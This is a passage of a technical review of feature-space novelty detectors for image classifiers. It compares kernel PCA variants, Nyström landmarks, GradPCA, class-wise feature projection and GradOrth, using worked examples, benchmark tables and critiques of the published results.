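A nearest-neighbour detector has to store all 1,281,167 ImageNet training vectors and search them for every new image. Fang and colleagues found that this took 15.59 milliseconds per image and used about 20 GiB of storage. CoRP needed 0.086 milliseconds and 29 MiB, and CoP needed 0.035 milliseconds and 22 MiB. These figures exclude the network's forward pass.

The storage figure for CoRP covers only the retained directions and the mean. Fang and colleagues (2025) report 0.464 milliseconds and 93 MiB for the same method with the same M. The extra 64 MiB is the size of the random weights, which are 2,048 × 4,096 numbers of 8 bytes each. The larger figures are safer for planning, though using 32-bit numbers would halve the storage. Even with the larger figures, CoRP is more than 30 times as fast as nearest neighbours and needs less than a hundredth of the storage.

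### The kernel-matrix version

Classic kernel PCA works with the kernel matrix, which holds k(a, b) for every pair of training images, and never computes Φ. This lets it use the Gaussian kernel exactly, but makes reconstruction error harder to compute. The method can find a new image's coordinates in the subspace, but it has no direct way to turn them back into a vector to subtract from the original.

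Fang and colleagues avoid this by using the equivalence from the previous section. Because the error equals the length of the projection onto the discarded directions, they can compute it without a reconstruction. They write this length in terms of the kernel as e_k(h) = ‖Aᵀk_h‖₂, where k_h holds the kernel values between the new image and every training image, and A holds the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with the smallest eigenvalues.

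This version needs far too much memory and computation for ImageNet. The kernel matrix would have about 1.6 trillion entries, compared with 17 million in CoRP's covariance matrix. Each new image would also require a kernel value for every training image, which would remove the main advantage over nearest neighbours.

Fang and colleagues compared the two versions on a subset of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training images, and the kernel-matrix version also detected novel images less well. Its average FPR95 remained higher than the best averages for CoP and CoRP when they varied the explained variance.

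The published formula may be partly responsible, because it computes a different quantity from e_Φ. Suppose the kernel is the ordinary dot product without centring, the training vectors are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0), and PCA keeps only the first direction. A new vector (0, 2, 5) has a reconstruction error of √(2² + 5²), or about 5.39. Its kernel values with the training vectors are 0 and 1, so the formula gives 1.

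Two things are missing. The formula multiplies each discarded coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, here 0.5, which shrinks the 2 to 1. It also ignores the 5, because no training vector extends in that direction, yet such directions are where a novel input should be easiest to detect. Without centring, the correct calculation is

e² = k(h, h) − Σ (a_j·k_h)²/λ_j

summed over the retained eigenvectors a_j with eigenvalues λ_j. It gives 29, the square of 5.39. The comparison on CIFAR-10 is therefore poor evidence that random features detect novel images better than the exact kernel does.

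### Setting the width, the number of random features and q

CoP has one setting, q, and CoRP adds γ and M. Fang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they selected both kernels by hand, "with carefully-tuned parameters". Their tuning curves plot FPR95 and AUROC averaged over the same novel datasets as the results, and they name no separate validation set. The 48.60% may therefore be somewhat better than a user would get on novel images not used for tuning. Nearest neighbours and energy have fewer settings, which could explain part of CoRP's lead.

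The width matters most. Suppose the feature vectors of two images are typically 45° apart if the images belong to the same class and 75° apart if they don't. With γ = 1, their kernel values are 0.56 and 0.23, a clear difference. With γ = 0.01, the values are 0.994 and 0.985, and the kernel adds almost nothing to CoP. With γ = 20, both values are below 0.00001, so the mapped vectors are all nearly perpendicular. Fang and colleagues found the best results at intermediate widths and recommend tuning γ separately for each training dataset.

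More random features improved detection throughout the range they tried. They also require a larger M × M covariance matrix, so the tests stopped at four times the number of original features on CIFAR-10 and twice the number on ImageNet. CoP works best when q is set to keep about 90% of the variance, while CoRP on ImageNet needs less.

A user without novel images can't choose these settings by minimizing the error on familiar images. As γ approaches zero, all images map to the same point and every error vanishes, and keeping all M directions has the same result. A more sensible procedure is to fix as much as possible in advance:

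1. Set M as high as memory allows, and check it by comparing the dot products of mapped features with exact kernel values for a few hundred pairs of images.
2. Compute the squared distances between unit-length features for random pairs of training images, and start with γ equal to 1 divided by their median. This common rule of thumb gives a typical pair a kernel value of 0.37.
3. Leave a tenth of the classes out when fitting the subspace, treat their images as novel, and compare a few values of γ and q around the starting point.
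4. Refit the subspace on all classes with the chosen settings before setting the threshold.

The third step is only a rough guide, because the network learned the left-out classes and gives them more distinctive features than truly novel images would have. This step can rule out bad settings but can't predict FPR95. Training a second network without those classes would make the test more realistic but would take much more compute.

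### Landmarks and learned kernels

Fang and colleagues (2025) replace the random features with the Nyström method, which builds the map from a small set of training images called landmarks. To map a new image, the user computes its kernel value with each of the M landmarks, then multiplies the resulting vector by a fixed matrix. This matrix is chosen so that dot products between the mapped landmarks equal their kernel values exactly. Unlike random Fourier features, this map depends on the data, so the choice of landmarks matters.

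They tested three ways of choosing 2,048 landmarks on the ordinary ResNet-50. Random choice gave an average FPR95 of 49.94%, slightly worse than CoRP's 48.60%. Choosing the training images with the highest negative energy, which the network is most confident about, gave 58.23%, while choosing those with the lowest gave 38.15%. The gain over CoRP therefore comes from selecting unusual training images rather than from the Nyström method itself.

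Fang and colleagues explain that unusual familiar images lie near the edge of the familiar region, where randomly chosen landmarks leave gaps. Covering the gaps lowers these images' errors, so the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs can be stricter. FPR95 improved most on scenes, falling on SUN from 61.50% with random landmarks to 43.47%, but got slightly worse on textures.

This selection makes the method depend on the classifier's head, since negative energy uses the logits. The score for a new image still uses only its features, but the selection makes the result harder to interpret as evidence about reconstruction error alone.

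The Nyström version is faster than CoRP, taking 0.212 milliseconds per image, and 1,024 landmarks did better than 4,096 random features. But it is much more sensitive to γ, and it needs to keep more than 99% of the variance, while CoRP needs to keep only a moderate share. Someone who can't tune on novel images may therefore prefer CoRP.

On a vision transformer, the simpler energy score had the lowest average FPR95 of the three, at 40.97%, compared with 41.92% for the Nyström version and 51.25% for CoRP. The Nyström version had a slightly higher average AUROC than energy, 88.92% against 87.94%. Even on the ResNet-50, the same paper lists an average FPR95 of 40.70% for the gradient norm, which is well below CoRP's, and an AUROC almost identical to CoRP's.

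Fang and colleagues also tried two ways of learning the kernel from the training data. One gives the random features unequal weights so that the kernel is high for two images of the same class and low for two images of different classes. Most weights become zero, which leaves fewer features to compute. The other learns the parameters of the Gaussian kernel by training a Gaussian process, a probabilistic classifier, on the unit-length features.

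Fang and colleagues report that both methods improved detection. Both use only training images and their labels, so they address the tuning problem. But a kernel that separates the known classes well may not separate them from unknown ones, and the researchers call for training objectives designed for novel inputs.

### GradPCA: a kernel made of gradients

In GradPCA, Seleznova and colleagues map each image to the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters, so they don't have to choose a kernel by hand. The dot product of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one image would change the output for the other.

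In a well-trained classifier, this kernel tends to be large for two images of the same class and small for images of different classes. Seleznova and colleagues call this neural tangent kernel alignment. If the alignment were perfect, all images of a class would have the same gradient, and the gradients of the whole training set would span at most C dimensions.

This makes PCA affordable. A covariance matrix of gradients would have one row and one column per parameter, often many millions, but under alignment the class averages contain nearly all the information. GradPCA therefore subtracts the overall average from the class averages and finds their principal directions from a C × C matrix of dot products. For a new image with centred gradient g, the score is

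s = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖

where P projects onto those directions. This is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the subspace, so a low value suggests a novel input. Like CoP, it ignores length, though it divides after centring instead of before.

GradPCA takes the gradient of a single output, but a classifier has C logits. Seleznova and colleagues describe the default output as the highest logit in one place and the average logit in another. The difference is easiest to see at the head's weights. There, the gradient of the average logit is h/C in every row, so GradPCA would amount to ordinary PCA on the features with an angle as the score. The gradient of the highest logit is h in the predicted class's row and zero elsewhere, so apart from the centring, the score would be the cosine between h and the predicted class's mean feature vector. GradPCA normally uses the parameters of the last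 hidden layer, where the two choices don't necessarily reduce to such simple scores, but a user should still check which one the code uses.

Seleznova and colleagues also prove a one-sided guarantee. If the mapped vectors of all familiar inputs lie exactly in a subspace, any input whose vector leaves that subspace must be novel. The reverse doesn't hold, since a novel input may lie inside it. Real gradients fill the subspace only approximately, so they derive a version with a tolerance: an input is certainly novel if

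s² < 1 − 2ε/(λ − ε)

Here λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the ideal covariance matrix, and ε is the largest error in estimating that matrix. The limit is 0.78 when ε is a tenth of λ, and it falls to zero once ε reaches a third of λ, at which point the guarantee covers no input. The theorem explains why the method can work, but it doesn't supply a usable threshold because a user can't observe λ or ε directly.

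In the same paper, Seleznova and colleagues independently tested CoRP on a ResNetv2-50 pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. CoRP had the best averages of all the detectors they compared, including their own.

| Novel inputs, FPR95 in percent | CoRP | GradPCA |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.17 | 17.20 |
| Places | 13.29 | 29.64 |
| LSUN, cropped | 5.07 | 8.28 |
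| LSUN, resized | 55.99 | 51.75 |
| iSUN | 58.07 | 56.93 |
| Textures | 0.12 | 3.41 |
| Average | 23.12 | 27.87 |

The benchmark includes cropped and resized versions of LSUN, a set of scene photographs. CoRP detected nearly all of the cropped images but fewer than half of the resized ones, so how a tester prepares the images can matter more than which of the two detectors they use.

Seleznova and colleagues recommend GradPCA because it performs consistently across networks, although it does not win every comparison. They found that detectors based on the geometry of familiar features, which include both GradPCA and CoRP, do best on pretrained networks, and this network suits them. GradPCA also needs a gradient for every image and processed just over 100 ImageNet images per second in their setup. Judging by their results, CoRP is the better first choice when a pretrained network's features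 are already available.

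## Choosing the feature projection

GradPCA, CoRP and ordinary PCA all fit a single subspace to the whole training set. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare this with fitting one subspace to each class. They also use projected features to compute scores, including the gradient norm, that normally use the original feature vector. They assume that the useful variation lies along a few directions while noise spreads over all of them, so that projection removes mostly noise.

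### The options

Without projection, a score uses h as the network produced it. Global projection replaces h with

ĥ = PPᵀ(h − μ) + μ

where μ is the mean of all training features and the columns of P are their main directions. Class projection does the same for each class c, using only that class's training features:

ĥ_c = P_cP_cᵀ(h − μ_c) + μ_c

Each feature vector h has C projected versions, one for each class. Class-predicted projection keeps only ĥ_ŷ, where ŷ is the class the network predicts from the original h. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also test the average of all C versions. In each case, they keep enough directions to explain a chosen share of the variance.

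In PyTorch, class-predicted projection takes four lines:

```
y = (h @ W.T + b).argmax(1)
x = h - mu[y]
z = torch.einsum('ndk,nd->nk', P[y], x)
h_hat = mu[y] + torch.einsum('ndk,nk->nd', P[y], z)
```

Here `mu` holds one mean per class and `P` one matrix of k directions per class. With 50 directions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, `P` has about 100 million entries for a ResNet-50, roughly 200 times as many as a global subspace of 256 directions. Each class subspace is also estimated from only that class's training images.

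### One feature vector, several errors

Suppose class A has the training features (4, 0) and (6, 0), and class B has (0, 4) and (0, 6). The class means are (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the overall mean is (2.5, 2.5). The direction between the class means explains 96% of the variance, so global PCA keeps it. Within class A the features vary only along (1, 0), and within class B only along (0, 1).

A new image has h = (3, 2). Its reconstruction errors are:

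| Projection | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Global | (3, 2) | 0 |
| Class A | (3, 0) | 2 |
| Class B | (0, 2) | 3 |
| Average of both classes | (1.5, 1) | 1.80 |

The image lies between the two classes, where there are no training images. The global subspace has to connect the class means, so it includes the empty space between them. The image's global error is even lower than that of the training image (6, 0), which is 0.71. With class A's subspace, the order is reversed because (6, 0) has an error of 0.

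Class subspaces would not help with the dog in the three-class example, since its features almost match those of a typical cat.

### How the projection enters each score

PCA error is the distance between h and its projection, so it has no unprojected version. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier follow Guan and colleagues in dividing this error by the length of h. Their class version computes an error for each of the C classes and takes the smallest, while their class-predicted version uses only the error for the predicted class. Kernel PCA error has the same options, but they fit the subspaces to the mapped features Φ(h) and don't divide the error by length.

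For the gradient norm, the projected features replace h and also pass through the head again, which gives new probabilities p̂ = softmax(Wĥ + b). The score becomes

S = ‖ĥ‖₁ · Σ |p̂_c − 1/C|

so both factors can change. The output term stays the same only if the discarded part of h leaves the differences between logits unchanged. The gradient norm needs a single feature vector, so it has no version that uses all C class projections separately.

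The next table shows the effect in the two-class example, using a head whose logits are h₁ − h₂ for class A and h₂ − h₁ for class B. The network predicts A for every vector in the table. The errors are lengths, not divided by the length of h.

| Feature vector | Gradient norm, no projection | Gradient norm, global | Gradient norm, class-predicted | Error, global | Error, class-predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
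| Typical A (5, 0) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed (3, 2) | 3.81 | 3.81 | 2.99 | 0 | 2 |
| Near tie (2.6, 2.4) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.57 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Large and mixed (5, 4) | 6.85 | 3.81 | 5.00 | 2.83 | 4 |

Without projection, the large mixed vector looks more familiar than the typical one because of its size. Global projection corrects this by moving it to (3, 2). Class-predicted projection moves it to (5, 0), which makes it identical to the typical vector.

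Class-predicted projection also makes the near tie harder to detect. The near tie starts with a low gradient norm because the network gives classes A and B similar probabilities. Projecting onto class A removes the evidence for class B, which raises the network's confidence and more than doubles the score. The mixed vector's score falls because the loss of feature size outweighs the gain in confidence. Whether class-predicted projection improves the gradient-norm score therefore depends on which kind of novel input is more common.

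Reconstruction error uses the part of h that the projection discards, while the gradient norm uses the part it keeps. Projecting onto a class subspace can therefore make an input look worse by one score and better by the other, as happens with the near tie.

### How the decision boundary comes back in

Unlike global reconstruction error, class-predicted error depends on the head through the predicted class. For example, the head above predicts B for an image of class B with features (1.8, 2.5), and the class-predicted error is 1.8. Adding 2 to class A's logit changes the prediction to A and raises this error to 2.5, although the features are the same. The global error stays at 0.49, and the smallest of the class errors stays at 1.8.

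A wrong label can therefore raise the class-predicted error, because the network compares the image with a class it doesn't belong to. In the original example, the two class errors are equal along the boundary, so the error doesn't jump there. Adding 2 to a logit moved the boundary away from that line and created a jump. The jump is largest when the head's boundaries lie far from where the class subspaces give equal errors.

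This can't catch every error. An image of class B with features (5, 0.2) gets the label A and a reconstruction error of only 0.2, because it resembles class A. The argument so far is also purely geometric, and the benchmark's paired tests of projection, described next, cover novel inputs but not errors on familiar classes.

### Measured gains

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared each score with its projected versions on the same combinations of training and novel data, using fine-tuned vision transformers and convolutional networks trained from scratch. A win means the projected version had the lower AUGRC.

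The gains are too large to be raw AUGRC values, so they are probably multiplied by 1,000. If so, the formula from the first section converts them to AUROC. Each unit of AUGRC corresponds to 0.4 points of AUROC when half of the inputs are novel, and to more with any other mixture.

| Score and projection | Network | AUGRC gain | Wins and losses | AUROC equivalent, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
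| PCA error, class-predicted | Convolutional | 38.6 | 32–0 | 15.4 |
| PCA error, class-predicted | Transformer | 11.6 | 26–6 | 4.6 |
| Gradient norm, class-predicted | Transformer | 5.91 | 25–7 | 2.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance, global | Convolutional | 24.1 | 50–14 | 9.6 |

Global projection also improved energy, maximum softmax probability and several related scores on transformers, but only by 0.50 to 0.65 units, or about a quarter of a point of AUROC. This gain is rarely worth the extra step.

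The main text doesn't state the baseline for PCA error. Ordinary PCA error already uses global projection, so the 38.6-unit gain probably comes from replacing global projection with class-predicted projection, not from projecting features that were previously unprojected.

The 38.6 may also be partly due to differences in training. For each version of a score, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used familiar validation images to choose between networks trained with and without dropout, which randomly switches off features during training. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 classes, the global and class-predicted versions of PCA error had different dropout settings in eight of nine combinations of dataset and training method. If the paired tests use these choices, they often compare two networks as well as two projections. On the transformers, the two versions of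 PCA error have the same dropout setting on every dataset, as do the projected and unprojected gradient norms, so the transformer gains, though smaller, are easier to attribute to projection.

The win counts are less decisive than they look. Each row for PCA error and the gradient norm adds up to 32, the number of pairings between the four training datasets and the eight novel datasets used with each. These pairings reuse the same networks and many of the same novel images, so they aren't 32 independent tests.

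Because a score can improve and still be poor, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also counted how often each score belonged to a top clique, the group of scores statistically indistinguishable from the best. On transformers, class-predicted projection increased the count from one to four for the gradient norm and from one to three for PCA error. On convolutional networks, PCA error joined two new top cliques, while the Mahalanobis distance joined none despite its large gain. These counts are probably somewhat optimistic for new data because they use whichever projected version of each score did best in the paired tests.

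For convolutional networks, they recommend class-predicted projection only for PCA error, and they don't recommend any projection for the gradient norm. For fine-tuned transformers, they recommend class-predicted projection for both PCA error and the gradient norm. Neither recommendation covers kernel PCA error. With a narrow kernel, that error already behaves much like a nearest-neighbour detector, so separate class subspaces probably help less.

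### Whether pretraining explains the difference

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference between architectures to neural collapse. In their view, features in the convolutional networks have collapsed so far that one shared subspace is enough. The transformers were pretrained on ImageNet before fine-tuning, and their features still vary along directions left over from pretraining. Class subspaces remove this variation better than a shared subspace does.

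In their example, a network learns to recognize dogs, foxes, wolves and coyotes during pretraining, but its later training data contain only dogs. The new "dog" region may then enclose all four animals. A fox is now a novel input, although the network already has features for it.

Their measurements do show weaker collapse in the transformers. Lower values mean stronger collapse, and each range covers four training datasets.

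| Measure | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between head weights and class means | 0.03–0.13 | 0.85–1.27 |
| Spread within classes, relative to spread between them | 0.002–0.010 | 0.012–0.037 |
| Unevenness of angles between class means | 0.065–0.105 | 0.132–0.251 |
| Unevenness of angles between weight rows | 0.053–0.075 | 0.036–0.045 |

The mismatch is the squared distance between the matrices of head weights and centred class means, after scaling each matrix to length 1. It is 0 for perfect alignment and 2 for unrelated matrices. The values for the convolutional networks correspond to a cosine of at least 0.94, and those for the transformers to cosines between 0.37 and 0.57. The weight rows are slightly more evenly spread in the transformers than in the convolutional networks, so the transformers' weaker collapse is in the features and their alignment with the head,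 not in the head alone.

The measured gains only partly fit this explanation. If a shared subspace were enough for convolutional networks, class-predicted projection should have helped PCA error little on them, but it helped most there. The two-class example suggests another reason for the gain. When classes are tight, the class-predicted error is close to the distance from the predicted class's mean, which is a good measure of novelty, while the global error misses any input that falls between the means. This explanation doesn't depend on directions left over from pretraining.

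The experiment also can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture, because all the convolutional networks were trained from scratch and all the transformers were pretrained. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite earlier work that found weaker collapse in transformers even without pretraining. Fine-tuning a pretrained convolutional network and training a transformer from scratch would help separate the two causes.

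They call their account of projection exploratory and acknowledge that collapse may not cause the differences they observed. They suggest testing this by training networks with controlled degrees of collapse. Until someone does, the recommendation for transformers rests on a pattern observed on small images, and it is worth checking by leaving out a few classes, as for the kernel width in the previous section.

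### Projecting the gradient instead

A user can also project the gradient instead of the features. *GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) takes the last-layer features of ten random training images per class for ImageNet, and five for the CIFAR datasets. It finds the main directions of these features without subtracting the mean, and keeps enough directions to retain 97% of the features' squared length. These directions form the columns of a matrix S. For a new image with last-layer gradient G, the score is the L2 norm of GSSᵀ, and a high score indicates a familiar input.

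At the last layer, projecting the gradient amounts to projecting the feature term of the score. Every row of G is a multiple of h, so every row of GSSᵀ is the same multiple of SSᵀh. The score is therefore ‖SSᵀh‖₂ times the L2 norm of the derivatives with respect to the logits. Projecting h before the head would also change the probabilities. Projecting the gradient leaves them unchanged, so it avoids the false confidence that class-predicted projection gave to the near tie.

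Not subtracting the mean can also matter. In the two-class example, the uncentred training features are equally strong along both axes, so Behpour and colleagues' method would keep both directions and the projection would have no effect.

The table gives average FPR95 in percent. ASH is a family of detectors that set most of an image's activations to zero.

| Network and training data | GradNorm | GradOrth | Best ASH variant |
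|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 40.29 | 18.88 | 22.73 |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 26.77 | 12.01 | 15.05 |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 45.98 | 33.35 | 41.40 |

(The paper prints GradOrth averages of 18.57% for ImageNet and 12.34% for CIFAR-10, but its figures for the separate novel datasets give the values above.)

The projection alone seems unlikely to halve FPR95 on ImageNet. It preserves about 97% of the squared length of familiar features, or 98.5% of their length. If it preserved only 80% of the squared length of a novel image's features, they would keep 89% of their length, so the image's score would fall by just 9% relative to a familiar image's. GradOrth also differs from GradNorm in using the L2 norm, and its pseudocode doesn't specify what replaces the missing label in the loss. Comparing GradOrth with the L2 norm of the unprojected gradient, using the same loss, would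 show how much the projection contributes.

Behpour and colleagues found that the L2 norm worked best for their score and said this was because it captures all dimensions equally. Huang and colleagues gave nearly the same reason for preferring the L1 norm, so that reason explains neither result. A better explanation may be that the L2 norm measures the length of the projection regardless of how the feature axes are oriented.

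This reduction to h doesn't work for the whole-network gradients that Wu and colleagues project, because their subspace is global even when they build it from class averages. They measured each subspace's relative error, which is the reconstruction error divided by the length of the gradient. With ten class averages, the relative error on test images was 0.68, so the subspace kept only 54% of the squared length. The error was 0.62 with ten principal directions and 0.08 with 200. They still used class averages for every ImageNet network to save computation.

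Wu and colleagues' ImageNet result for ResNet-50 depends heavily on one dataset, Places. Four detectors that used the projected gradients had an FPR95 of 0.00% on its photographs, with an AUROC of 99.99% or 100%, but FPR95 never fell below 35% with the other three networks. They interpret this as a sign that ImageNet and Places differ greatly in gradient space, and illustrate the difference with one image from each. But Places contains ordinary scenes, and only one network separated them perfectly, so differences in how the images were prepared should be checked first. Without Places, ReAct has an average FPR95 of 30.70% on projected gradients, slightly worse than its 29.77% on ordinary features. Energy still improves clearly, from 54.83% to 37.20%.

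Their results on a vision transformer have no such anomaly. The best detector on projected gradients had an average FPR95 of 23.75%, compared with 29.17% for the best detector on ordinary features. On CIFAR-10, the projected gradients beat the best baseline by less than one point on three of four networks and by 11 points on the fourth, a MobileNet. Transformer users who can run a full backward pass for every image have some reason to try projected gradients, but class-predicted projection of the features is a better first choice because it requires only a forward pass.
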